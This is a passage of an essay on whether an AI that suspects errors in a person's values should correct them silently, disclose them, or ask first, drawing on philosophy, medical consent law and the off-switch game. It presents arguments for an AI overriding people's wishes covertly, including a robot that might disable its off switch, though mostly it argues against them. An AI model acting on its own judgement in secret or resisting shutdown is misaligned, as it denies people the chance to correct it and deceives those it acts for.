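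You could argue that an AI can be trusted with secrets because it would extrapolate better than we do and wouldn't share our evolved urge to meddle. But an AI that understood Fred this well would probably be very good at explaining things to him, so it would need to stay silent less often.

In the passage where Yudkowsky does ask for silence, he asks the AI to keep quiet about its reasoning, which is different from concealing its actions. Elsewhere in the essay he hopes that an AI shaping the world would work through a small set of rules that people could learn, and that these would operate "scrutably", so that people could understand and predict what happens to them. He lists this as an optional feature too. An AI could satisfy both requests by telling you that it has replaced the bleach with water, without lecturing you on what you truly value.

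Any extra freedom the argument gives superhuman systems doesn't extend to every AI. Arbital recommends having an AI act on humanity's extrapolated volition only if the AI is extremely advanced and its makers are extremely confident they can align it. It advises against trying this with the first advanced AI they build, which should probably carry out limited tasks instead.

### Granting a wish no faster than the person can follow

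A participant in an online debate about extrapolated volition suggests a compromise. Suppose someone wants a blue box because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in the red one. The AI should let them take the blue box, then convince them that they want the red one before handing it over. More generally, it should grant an extrapolated wish no faster than it can convince the person that the wish is theirs. But if the blue box would kill them, the AI should withhold it at once, because they would die before the AI could explain.

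This emergency exception fits the asymmetry between stopping and steering, since withholding the box stops something. It also applies where the AI is least likely to have misread the person. Yudkowsky guesses that the more obvious a necessity is, the more likely people's extrapolated wishes are to agree about it. For the same reason, he thinks we would want an AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid", but not to do our work for us or decide our future.

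Another participant doubts that a very powerful AI would ever need the exception, because it could build a third box, put a diamond inside, paint it blue and hand it over. This ingenious solution would prevent the death and avoid an argument. But it would still correct the error silently, and it would leave the person more confident that blue boxes are safe.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a constraint that helps explain what is wrong with this. An AI may use a policy only if the policy isn't expected to increase the errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. Where the evidence is reliable, the AI may also help reduce those errors, though cautiously, because it can be wrong about what counts as one. With the third box, the belief that it contains a diamond becomes true, but the mistaken belief about blue boxes gets stronger. Quietly swapping the bleach for water has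 the same defect, because the person still thinks they keep water in that cupboard, and next time there may be nobody there to swap the glass.

An emergency can justify acting before explaining, but it gives the AI no reason to keep quiet once the danger has passed. Explaining can also work well. *Constructive Alignment* reports earlier research in which students based their educational preferences partly on inaccurate folk theories and changed those preferences when the researchers corrected the theories.

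### Losing the chance to catch a mistake

The obvious objection to silent correction is that the AI may be wrong and the person may be the only one who can tell. Suppose the AI thinks someone is about to drink bleach, but they are reaching for it to clean the sink. If the AI says "That's bleach", they say "I know", and the mistake does no harm. If it silently swaps the bleach for water, the sink stays dirty, nobody finds out why, and the AI may even wrongly record that it saved a life.

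*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises two worries about correcting people's stated judgements before an AI learns from them. The correction might remove valuable information, and someone could abuse it to discard feedback they found inconvenient. Both problems would be much harder to notice if nobody told people that their judgements had been corrected.

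One answer is to have someone else do the checking. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the outcome of the extrapolation before the AI acted on it and could only tell it to proceed or stop. For one person's values, the equivalent might be a trusted friend or a doctor who reviews what the AI plans to do. This reviewer could catch abuse and gross errors, but probably wouldn't know about the sink.

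The AI could also predict whether the person would object if they found out, and hold back if so. Yudkowsky wants something like this for humanity, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". But the prediction comes from the same model of the person that may contain the mistake, so an AI that wrongly thinks a person wants a drink will also predict that they'd be grateful for it.

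A better reply is that people's objections may be weak evidence of a mistake when the AI is very reliable. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) explains when an agent should give up a conclusion because of a warning that the conclusion is wrong. If the warnings are usually right, an agent that always yields to them will do better than one that never does, because it will drop more mistaken conclusions than correct ones. A person's objection can serve as such a warning, but whether objections are usually right depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 corrections and tells people about all of them, and people object to 80% of the mistaken corrections and 10% of the good ones.

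| Mistaken corrections out of 1,000 | Mistakes prevented by always yielding | Good corrections lost by always yielding |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 |

The people in the two rows are equally good at spotting mistakes. When the less reliable AI yields to them, it prevents two mistakes for every good correction it loses. When the more reliable AI yields, it loses 99 good corrections to prevent 8 mistakes. Unless those 8 are far more serious than the rest, the more reliable AI shouldn't yield every time.

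This is a good argument against always obeying objections, but it doesn't show that the AI should avoid hearing them. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* notes that the case for always yielding assumes the agent can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better. An AI that hears "It's for the sink" can look for a sponge. If it checks even moderately well, it can prevent most of the 8 mistakes and keep most of the 99 good corrections, which a silent AI can't do. *ARCHES* mentions a rule under which an AI defers to people when they will later believe that it should have. A silent AI can't learn to follow that rule from experience, because people who don't know about a correction never form a view on whether the AI should have deferred to them.

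Anyone defending secrecy therefore has to show, in each case, that hearing the person's objection would do more harm than good. This is easy when the AI has only seconds to act, though it can still explain itself afterwards and learn from the answer. It is much harder when the AI claims that the person could never understand the explanation or would be harmed by it, because that claim is also a judgement about the person, and they have no chance to correct it.

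## The case for telling people and letting them decide

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described an emergency much like the glass of bleach. A man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, anyone may seize him and turn him back. This doesn't really infringe his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and he doesn't desire to fall into the river.

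So far Mill agrees with the defenders of silent correction that a helper may act on the wish behind a choice. But if the man only *might* fall, Mill thinks nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him cross. Mill makes exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

An AI that suspects an error in someone's values is usually like a bystander who sees a risk and has time to give a warning. Its suspicion may be wrong, and even if it is right, the AI may be overlooking something the person cares about. By Mill's rule, it should tell the person what it suspects and let them decide.

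Sometimes a warning is impossible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, the man speaks only Japanese and the bystander can't make him understand. A soft paternalist, who would interfere only with choices that are uninformed or not truly voluntary, would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he does, he may cross. An AI whose explanation would take years of education is in a similar position. Soft paternalism would let it delay something dangerous while it looks for a way to explain, but wouldn't let it make the decision for people.

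### How voluntary is voluntary enough

The philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this idea into a detailed theory. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's rule that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. Feinberg was writing about the law, but he also accepted soft paternalism between individuals.

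Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* lists the defects that make a choice less than fully voluntary: coercion, a relevant mistake of fact, an emotional state that prevents clear thinking, faulty reasoning, and lack of thought. Since most choices have some of these defects, Feinberg asks only whether a choice is voluntary *enough*. His threshold rises with the size of the possible harm and with how hard it would be to reverse, so somebody should check that you mean it before you sell your house on a whim, but not before you order dinner on one.

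Several of the errors an AI might find would count as defects on this list. Fred's guess about the boxes is a mistake of fact, and so is the green-shoes campaigner's belief about their own motives. But an unusual desire isn't a defect. Feinberg (1971) observes in *Legal Paternalism* that perfectly rational people can have desires that other perfectly rational people find unreasonable, so an odd desire is weak evidence that someone can't reason.

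The theory also rejects overruling someone on the grounds that they will be grateful later. Arneson imagines young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older people tend to regret starting. Feinberg's test concerns the quality of the choice they make now, so nobody may overrule them for the sake of their older selves. An AI that predicts their regret can still tell them about it, and some may decide not to start.

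Arneson himself thinks Feinberg is too strict. He argues that a right to make your own choices protects an important interest, but that some interferences barely affect that interest and prevent enormous harm. He calls forbidding those fanaticism. This is a strong objection to an absolute ban on overriding people, but it doesn't give an AI much reason for secrecy. Seat-belt laws are paternalistic, yet drivers know about them and can campaign against them.

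Feinberg also predicts that adults who are treated as children will become like children and lose the power to judge for themselves. Yudkowsky has almost the same fear about people who get used to asking an AI for their philosophy, but he concludes that the AI should explain less. They are worried about different kinds of help. Someone who is told about one suspected error and has to decide what to do about it is exercising their judgement, while someone given a finished account of how to live may not be.

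### Arguing without overruling

Mill would stop after the warning, but the philosopher Julian Savulescu thinks doctors should go further. Patients can make choices that rest on mistaken judgements of value and don't express their autonomy. A doctor who only supplies facts does nothing about such mistakes. Savulescu wants doctors to form a view of what would be best for the patient overall and argue for it, without imposing it if the patient still disagrees. He calls this "rational, non-interventional paternalism". An AI following his advice could tell the campaigner that their hostility to green shoes seems to come from bitterness, give its evidence, and say that it thinks they should stop, but it would let them carry on if they chose to.

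An anaesthetist replied to Savulescu that patients are fully autonomous only if they make their own decisions. On this view, a doctor should say which medical course they think is best, but otherwise help patients decide for themselves. The reply seems stronger for an AI than for a doctor. A doctor's training gives patients some reason to defer to their medical opinion, but it's much less clear what would make an AI an authority on whether someone should be less bitter.

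Anyone who argues with people also needs to know when to stop. In *Paternalistic persuasion*, Fleisje (2023) tries to work out where that point is, using recorded conversations at a Norwegian hospital. In one, a cancer patient choosing between two equally effective drugs rejects the one her doctor suggests because she has heard that it causes incapacitating numbness. The doctor explains how to avoid severe numbness, and the patient changes her mind. In another, a man who needs a kidney stone operation dreads a spinal anaesthetic and wants to be unconscious instead. The doctor keeps arguing for the spinal anaesthetic until the man hesitantly consents, although he still seems to want to be unconscious.

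Fleisje says that the first doctor *convinced* her patient, while the second merely *persuaded* hers and so acted paternalistically. An AI could use the same distinction. If the campaigner eventually gives in and says "Fine, have it your way", the AI hasn't corrected an error, and it should go back to treating the campaign as something the campaigner wants.

### Where the AI's authority comes from

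Another argument for telling people is that an AI's right to act for them depends on their permission, which doesn't cover silent correction. Suppose Maria lets an AI manage her time and money because it acts on her values. The AI then concludes that her devotion to the family business is only guilt towards her parents, and quietly starts steering her away from it. Maria gave it permission to follow the values she has shown it, and she still believes it is doing so. That permission doesn't cover the new policy, which she has never heard of. Similarly, an accountant who decides that a client is too generous to her brother and quietly reduces the payments has stopped acting for the client, even if he is right that the payments were too generous.

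The AI therefore can't appeal to Maria's authority while hiding the finding that changed its behaviour. Nor can it rely on knowing better than she does, unless knowing better is enough to give someone power over another person's life. The argument allows exceptions for emergencies, since you don't need a stranger's permission to pull him off a collapsing bridge. Maria could also have told the AI in advance to act on such findings without mentioning them, but then its authority would still come from something she knowingly agreed to.

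Defenders of informed consent usually say that people who decide in ignorance aren't deciding autonomously. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises autonomy, though there may still be reasons to give people access to information. If he is right, Maria's decisions remain autonomous even while the AI hides its finding from her. The argument from authority would still hold, because it concerns what the AI does in her name.

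*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a formal model that helps show what people lose when an AI doesn't tell them about an error, even when its help works. In the model, *x* is the resources a person can use, including information, *c* is personal characteristics such as physical strength, and *s* is the conditions of their society. The person chooses a way *f* of using the resources, which produces *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), the things they manage to do and be. Their freedom, *Q*, is the set of every *b* they could reach by choosing differently.

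In Fred's case, moving the diamond or telling him where it is could produce the same *b*, in which he has the diamond. But telling him also adds to *x*, because he learns that his guesses about boxes can be wrong and that the helper can check them. That may enlarge *Q* by letting him make choices he couldn't make before. An AI that judged its help only by *b* would rate the two actions equally.

### Lying, withholding and failing to volunteer

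An AI that told people everything it noticed about them would be unbearable, so some kinds of silence must be acceptable. Maria's AI could withhold from her its suspicion about her guilt in three ways.

- *Lying:* Maria asks whether it has changed how it plans her week, and it says no.
- *Withholding:* it has changed its plans because of the suspicion, and deliberately keeps this from her.
- *Failing to volunteer:* it hasn't acted on the suspicion and doesn't bring it up, but would answer truthfully if she asked.

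Some followers of Kant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, forbid lying even to prevent one person from harming another, which would certainly rule out lying to people for their own good. (Some AI developers' honesty rules also treat lying more strictly than silence.)

A person doesn't have to be that strict to see what is wrong with a well-meant lie. Arneson imagines exaggerating the health risks of smoking to Sally so that she won't smoke. Sally might have weighed the true risks against the pleasure and smoked anyway. She still makes the decision after hearing the lie, but the liar has already weighed the risks for her.

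Withholding information often does less damage than lying, because people can find it elsewhere. Sally, for example, can read about smoking in any library. But if an AI has inferred something about Maria's motives from years of her messages, it may be the only one who can tell her. If it withholds the finding and acts on it, the effect is close to that of a lie.

Not volunteering a theory about someone's values can be reasonable. Mill supports warning labels on poisons because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the drug is dangerous, but Maria might well prefer not to hear a machine's theory about her and her parents. The AI could say that it has a thought about why she works so much and ask whether she wants to hear it. If she says no, it doesn't wrong her by keeping quiet, as long as it also doesn't use the theory in its plans.

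### The duty to disclose in medicine

Courts have turned these distinctions into rules for doctors. The leading American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury consulted the neurosurgeon William Spence about severe back pain. Spence operated without telling him of a roughly 1% risk of paralysis, and Canterbury became paralysed soon afterwards. Spence defended his silence partly by arguing that hearing about the risk might deter patients from surgery they needed. The court held that what a doctor must disclose depends on what the patient needs to know to make a decision, not on what other doctors usually say.

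British law took longer to reach this point. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court reverses informed consent ruling* (2015) recounts that in the mid-1980s, a majority of the House of Lords left it largely to doctors to decide how much to tell patients. Patients couldn't win a lawsuit over an undisclosed risk if other reasonable doctors would also have kept quiet about it. The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) replaced that rule.

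Nadine Montgomery's doctor didn't tell her that a vaginal birth carried a 9–10% risk of a serious complication, which then occurred. According to the Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the doctor kept quiet because most women who heard about the risk opted for a caesarean, which she thought wasn't in their interests. She was probably right about what they would choose, and they needed to know about the risk because it would affect that choice.

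Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary (2015), a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the same situation, or if the doctor knows or should know it would matter to this particular patient. Percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, and the doctor has to talk with the patient to find out what matters to her. Under the judgment, bombarding patients with technical information doesn't fulfil the duty. Patients can also decline to hear about the risks.

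This would be a good test for deciding what an AI has to volunteer. Maria's AI needn't mention that she likes a lamp because it resembles her grandmother's, but it should mention anything that could change her career decisions. The part of the test about the particular patient would demand more of an AI than of most doctors, because a doctor may have met a patient only twice, while an AI that has spent years learning Maria's values should know what she would find significant.

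The law does allow doctors to withhold information in some cases, under the therapeutic exception. Serjeants' Inn (2016), a set of barristers' chambers, gives the examples of a doctor who believes disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health and an unconscious patient who needs treatment. The court in *Canterbury* had in mind patients who might become too ill or distraught on hearing of a risk to decide rationally, or who might be harmed by the news itself.

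The judges in both cases insisted that this exception was narrow, for much the same reason. A doctor may not withhold information simply because the patient might then refuse a treatment that the doctor thinks she needs. The duty to disclose matters most when the information could change the patient's decision. If doctors could keep quiet whenever they expected a change for the worse, the duty would disappear in the cases where doctor and patient disagreed.

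This rules out the most tempting reason for silent correction, that the person would hear the explanation and reject it. An AI could still appeal to the exception for serious harm, but it would need evidence that telling this person would seriously harm them, and how often disclosure does that is an empirical question. Even then, the exception only lets a doctor keep quiet about a risk of an operation. It doesn't let a surgeon operate on a conscious and capable patient without the patient's knowledge, which is much closer to silently changing someone's values.

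### When the error affects the person's judgement

Some errors damage the judgement a person needs to assess them. Suppose a man wrongly believes that anyone who gives him advice wants to control him. If an AI tells him he is wrong, he will conclude that it wants to control him too. A defender of silent correction can argue that telling him is pointless, because his answer will only repeat the error.

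Mill's exceptions allow for people who can't think properly, and the law has a test for identifying them. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. To overturn that presumption, an assessor must find that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The assessor judges capacity for one decision at one time, and can't infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice.

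The suspicious man would probably count as able to decide for himself. He can understand what the AI has told him, weigh it and reject it, and the law would usually treat his distrust as part of his character. A drawback of letting people decide is that some will keep errors that a silent AI could have corrected. But letting the AI disqualify people for being wrong about themselves would rule out nearly everyone.

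With suicidal patients, the difficulty is often in weighing the information. Someone with severe depression may be able to repeat everything a doctor has said about treatment and recovery, but be unable to believe that any of it could apply to them. An assessor may then find that they currently lack the capacity to refuse treatment, which allows clinicians to keep them safe and treat the depression. Their capacity may return as they recover.

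Feinberg's rising threshold also favours intervening, because no harm is greater or less reversible than death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that since we all know we could become depressed, we would all agree at least to short-term interventions to find out whether a suicidal person is depressed and to try to treat the depression.

Capacity tests can still wrongly pass someone whose depression has changed what they care about but left their reasoning intact. Such a patient can understand the prospect of recovery, weigh it, and give it no value. An assessor could also ask whether these values are really the patient's own, but the AI was already struggling with that question, and the assessor may be no better at answering it.

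The tests may also label someone with sound judgement incompetent. *How to reveal disguised paternalism* describes how a doctor can declare a competent patient incompetent, so that overruling them looks like protecting them. This is easier when the threshold for competence rises with the stakes, because patients then have to prove more if their choice frightens the doctor.

An AI that assessed people's capacity would face a worse version of this problem, because it would be judging whether someone was fit to disagree with its own finding and could treat the disagreement as a sign of incapacity. Someone else should assess capacity, preferably a clinician who talks to the person and doesn't start from the AI's conclusion.

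If a clinician finds that someone lacks the capacity to make a decision, other people may have to make it, but that doesn't give them a general right to deceive the person. They can say plainly what they are doing and why, and explain more as the person recovers. An AI can be just as open with someone in crisis while helping them reach support. It can also respect people's decisions without being obliged to carry them out.

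### Leaving recoverable choices to people

Letting people decide is easier to defend when they can undo their mistakes. In an online debate about extrapolated volition, one participant asks readers to imagine they are about to leave Earth for thirty years on a ship stocked with food. Either they choose the food now, with no time for research, or an expert chooses it based on their bodies' needs, without their input.

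Another participant would accept the expert's choice of food, provided the expert really understood nutrition, but replies that nutrition is an unusually factual subject and that experts are much less reliable on questions that depend on what someone wants. This participant would prefer an AI that offers people expert advice and lets them choose for themselves wherever they can recover from a mistake. The first participant answers that if an expert's decisions are more reliable than yours, you should let the expert decide, even though the expert isn't perfect, and that people who decide for themselves can also make the wrong decision.

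But the food example allows only one attempt, which matters a lot. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and you are right 60% of the time. If the decision is final, you should leave it to the expert. But if you can tell when you have chosen badly and try again, with the same 60% chance each time, you have a 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% chance of getting it right within three attempts. The expert would also do better with more attempts, but only by finding out which earlier ones had failed. For that, you would have to know what the expert had done and be able to complain about it.

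The calculation assumes that mistakes do little harm and are easy to recognise. That isn't true of an addiction or a ruined marriage, and some mistakes are fatal. But an AI can often help make a choice easier to undo. Suppose the AI tells Maria its suspicion about her guilt, and she finds it convincing and wants to sell the family business next week. The AI could suggest that she take three months away from the business first. If she misses the work, the suspicion was probably wrong, and she still has the business.

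## The case for asking first, or securing consent in advance

Suppose the AI tells Maria that guilt may be behind her devotion to the family business, and she doesn't reply. If it only had to inform her, it might take her silence as permission and start booking her fewer hours, whereas an AI that asks first would change nothing until she said yes.

According to the argument from permission, the AI should respect Maria's decision because it acts in her name. The case for asking is based on the AI's uncertainty about whether it has found an error in her values. Even an AI that cared only about results would have a reason to ask, because Maria may know whether it is right.

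### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot would let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to a human. It wants to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what *U* is, or even whether it is positive. The robot has three options.

- It can act at once without consulting her, and she gets *U*.
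- It can announce the action and wait. She either lets it go ahead and gets *U*, or switches it off and gets 0.
- It can switch itself off, and she gets 0.

If the action is correcting a suspected error, these options roughly match silent correction, asking, and leaving the matter alone.

The simplest case assumes that the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones. If the robot waits for her decision, it then acts only when the action is good for her. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U*, the action's value to her, could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

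They also show how much the robot gains by waiting instead of taking the next best option. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −100. The possible benefit adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the average, and the possible harm subtracts 0.1 × 100 = 10. The gain from waiting is the smaller of these two amounts, 9.

This reason to wait gets weaker if the robot is more certain or the human is less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler has no idea when stopping would be sensible, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the exact trade-off:

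gain from waiting = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*

*S* measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's real value, and *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her answers are unrelated to the real value, *S* is zero, and waiting for them only exposes the robot to random interference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the point a decade later, arguing that an irrational human or an overconfident AI weakens the case for deferring.

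Designers can't solve this by making the AI as unsure as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. An AI that asked Maria to confirm every inference about her would always defer to her but would help her very little.

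Another limitation of the game is that the human's response is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. An AI with years of Maria's messages has such a source, and could keep reading instead of asking her. Uncertainty gives it a reason to find out more, but not necessarily by asking. Still, asking can reveal things that no amount of reading would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew someone's values exactly might not know a fact that the person knows, such as that the bleach is for the sink.

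### When acting on inferred preferences does better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order from a human at each step and either obeys or does something else. The human knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong action, and she is less likely to make a mistake when it would be worse for her. The robot has to estimate what she wants from her orders so far.

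They prove that if the robot's model of the human is right, acting on its best estimate never does worse on average than obeying every order, and it does better unless the human never makes mistakes. For example, if someone has asked for decaf every evening for a year and one evening just says "coffee", they probably still want decaf. As the robot learns more, it disobeys more often, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one available. Its advantage over obeying every order is eventually largest with people who make the most mistakes, though it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less informative.

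The formal support for acting on inferred values is good, but it depends heavily on the model of those values being right. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the human could care about ten features of each action. When they removed some of those features from the robot's model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still ended up doing as well as possible.

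Maria's AI could easily have the first problem. Suppose it tracks her income, sleep and free time, but its model can't represent her wish to keep her grandfather's name above the door. Her long hours will then look like a mistake, and more data about her hours won't correct that.

Milli and colleagues found a way for a robot to detect when its model of human values is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether any set of values in its model could explain each one. If too many orders can't be explained, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped the robot when its model was incomplete and did no lasting harm when it wasn't. Likewise, if an AI learning human values can't explain someone's choices by any values it knows of, it should consider that its model may be missing a value before it concludes that the person is mistaken.

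Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their robot, however, can't ask questions. It has to choose between following an order and acting on its own estimate, and an order is usually weaker evidence than an answer. When Maria tells the AI to book her another Saturday at the shop, the AI doesn't learn how she would respond to the suggestion that she feels guilty. If she hears the suggestion and still wants the Saturday, the AI has learned much more. The finding that inference can beat obedience therefore doesn't show that it beats asking.

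### A worked example

A made-up example shows when asking is worthwhile. An AI thinks that some feature of a person's values is an error, with probability *p*. Correcting a real error gains 10, "correcting" something the person truly values loses 100, and leaving it alone scores 0. Asking costs 0.5 in time and annoyance. The person answers correctly with probability *q*, and the AI does what they say. The average scores are:

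- silent correction: 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*)
- asking: 10*pq* − 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) − 0.5

| *p* (chance it is an error) | *q* (chance of a correct answer) | Silent correction | Asking | Leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −1 | 7.55 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 8.9 | 8.855 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the AI is probably right, but silent correction still loses on average because nine successes together gain 90 and one mistake loses 100. Asking prevents most of the mistakes. In the second row, the AI is almost certainly right, and silent correction is better by 0.045.

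An AI would have to be extremely well calibrated to benefit from that margin. Suppose it claims to be 99% sure but is right only 95% of the time when it says so. Silent correction then scores 4.5 and asking scores 8.275. By keeping quiet, the AI gains 0.045 if its confidence is justified and loses 3.775 if its confidence is four percentage points too high. If it never tells people about the errors it finds, it can't learn whether its confidence is justified.

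The results also depend on the loss of 100. If the person could easily undo a wrong correction, a loss of 5 might be more realistic. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.95, silent correction would then score 8.5, slightly more than the 8.025 for asking. But people can only undo corrections they know about, so this is an argument for acting first and telling them straight afterwards.

The third row is the hardest case for asking. The flaw has damaged the person's judgement so much that their answer is no better than a coin toss. Asking then amounts to choosing at random between correcting the error and leaving it alone, with a penalty of 0.5, so it is never the best option, whatever *p* is. At *p* = 0.9, the AI should leave the error alone. If *p* were 0.95, silent correction would score 4.5 and asking only 1.75. So defenders of silent correction have a real case when the AI is very confident and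 the person can't give a useful answer.

But the answers don't have to be very good for asking to beat leaving the matter alone. At *p* = 0.9, *q* only has to be above about 0.55. Careless phrasing can also lower *q*, because the way the AI phrases the question can change the answer.

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error in the off-switch game, they assume that people are usually wrong only when little is at stake. With β = 10 in their formula, a person would refuse a correction worth 10 about 27% of the time, but would accept a bad one worth −100 only about once in 22,000 times. Flaws in a person's values may not follow this pattern. A severely depressed person, for example, may be most mistaken about the things that matter most to them.

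### Asking while the answers are still good

If someone can't answer well now, the AI may be able to use an answer they gave earlier. Suppose a person's answers are 95% reliable when they are well and 50% reliable in a crisis. At *p* = 0.9, following the earlier answer instead of the one given in the crisis raises the score from −1 to 7.55. If circumstances have changed and the earlier answer is only 85% reliable, the score is still 5.65. This can help with an adult whose judgement comes and goes, but not with the toddler, who has never been able to give a good answer.

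Psychiatry already uses self-binding directives to secure consent in advance. In such a directive, a person instructs others to override a later wish of theirs in stated circumstances. It is also called a Ulysses contract, because Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release while he could hear the sirens. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) explain in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* that users of mental health services can consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment during a future crisis.

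Some places in Europe, North America and Australasia have started to provide for directives in law. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) reports that directives have had no legal backing of their own in England and Wales. It describes a directive there as a request that should inform, but does not bind, the people who decide on involuntary treatment. Two doctors and a specially approved professional still have to agree that detention is necessary and lawful.

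*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest study of patients' views on these directives. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The researchers analysed replies from 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. When asked whether a self-binding statement was a good idea, 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, 120 (13%) said neither yes nor no, and 90 (10%) said probably or definitely no.

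The researchers then looked at the reasons people gave. After discarding unclear answers, they had 565, of which 463 (82%) came from supporters. The figure is higher than 77% partly because undecided people were much less likely to explain themselves. Among the supporters, 411 said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Eight people mentioned reducing the risk of suicide. One described becoming suicidal during episodes, convinced at the time that they truly wanted to die, and feeling extremely grateful afterwards to be alive. This person wanted others to follow the plan they had made when well.

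These people have identified what they consider an error in their own values and rejected it in advance. They also had some idea of what they were supporting, because 165 of the 463 supporters had experienced involuntary detention.

Of the 65 people who explained why they were against directives, 33 had practical worries, such as changing their mind and forgetting to update the document, and 26 said their thinking when unwell is still valid. One person said that when manic they were happy and productive and moved their life forward in important ways. A directive against mania might suppress something this person values.

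The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed it (counting carers, who had their own version), and people who liked the idea may have been more likely to reply. The question also began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which invites agreement. It was about respecting the contents of a care plan after the person no longer agrees with it, and didn't mention detention or forced treatment. The survey is still good evidence that many people with bipolar disorder want their earlier decisions to count for more than the ones they make later, in a crisis.

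### What happened when Jessica changed her mind

Stephenson and colleagues describe what they believe is the first published case of someone using such a directive. The patient, whom they call Jessica, is a mother in her fifties who has lived with bipolar disorder for decades. She wanted doctors to admit her to hospital promptly if she became severely manic, because earlier episodes had damaged her career and personal life. She also knew she might refuse admission.

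Jessica's directive described how she behaves when she can no longer make decisions about her care. The team postponed one meeting about it because she was depressed and seemed unable to imagine recovering, even though she could still make basic decisions about her treatment. When they resumed, she added a note that her thinking had cleared, and a psychiatrist recorded that she had the capacity to make the directive.

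As Jessica became manic during a later episode, she first agreed with the document and then rejected it, saying she had written it while depressed, which was partly true. The note about her recovery and the psychiatrist's assessment helped the clinicians deal with this objection. They detained her, and almost a year later she said they should follow the wishes she had expressed when well.

Approval after a change can't justify the change by itself, but Jessica's approval is much more persuasive because she had also asked for this treatment beforehand. Even so, this is a single case, and she was keen to tell other people about directives.

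The case also shows how easily an advance instruction can fail. At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica during the crisis, and only two used her document. An AI would remember an instruction more easily, but someone other than the AI should judge whether the circumstances it describes have arisen, as with any test of capacity.

An AI could ask for this kind of instruction before it has found anything. It might ask Maria what she'd like it to do if it ever suspects that guilt is driving one of her decisions, or whom it should contact if she seems to be in danger. If someone has had suicidal crises, the most useful instruction would cover what helps and who should be with them. The AI shouldn't wait until the next crisis to ask whether their wish to die is an error, because they may be least able to answer then, and they need help whatever they say.

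### Consenting in advance to not being told

Jessica authorised people to override her, but not to hide it from her. She knew they were detaining her, she could object, and she later revised the document to ask that the police attend only if necessary. She couldn't have made that change if the treatment had been secret.

People sometimes agree to have information withheld from them. Participants in a blinded drug trial agree not to be told which treatment they're getting. But they know the possible treatments and roughly how long the trial will last, and in an emergency doctors can find out which one they received. A person could give an AI similar permission. Maria might say, "If you think I'm overworking out of guilt, book me fewer Saturdays and don't tell me until the end of the summer." She has named the suspected error, limited what the AI can do about it, and set a date for finding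 out.

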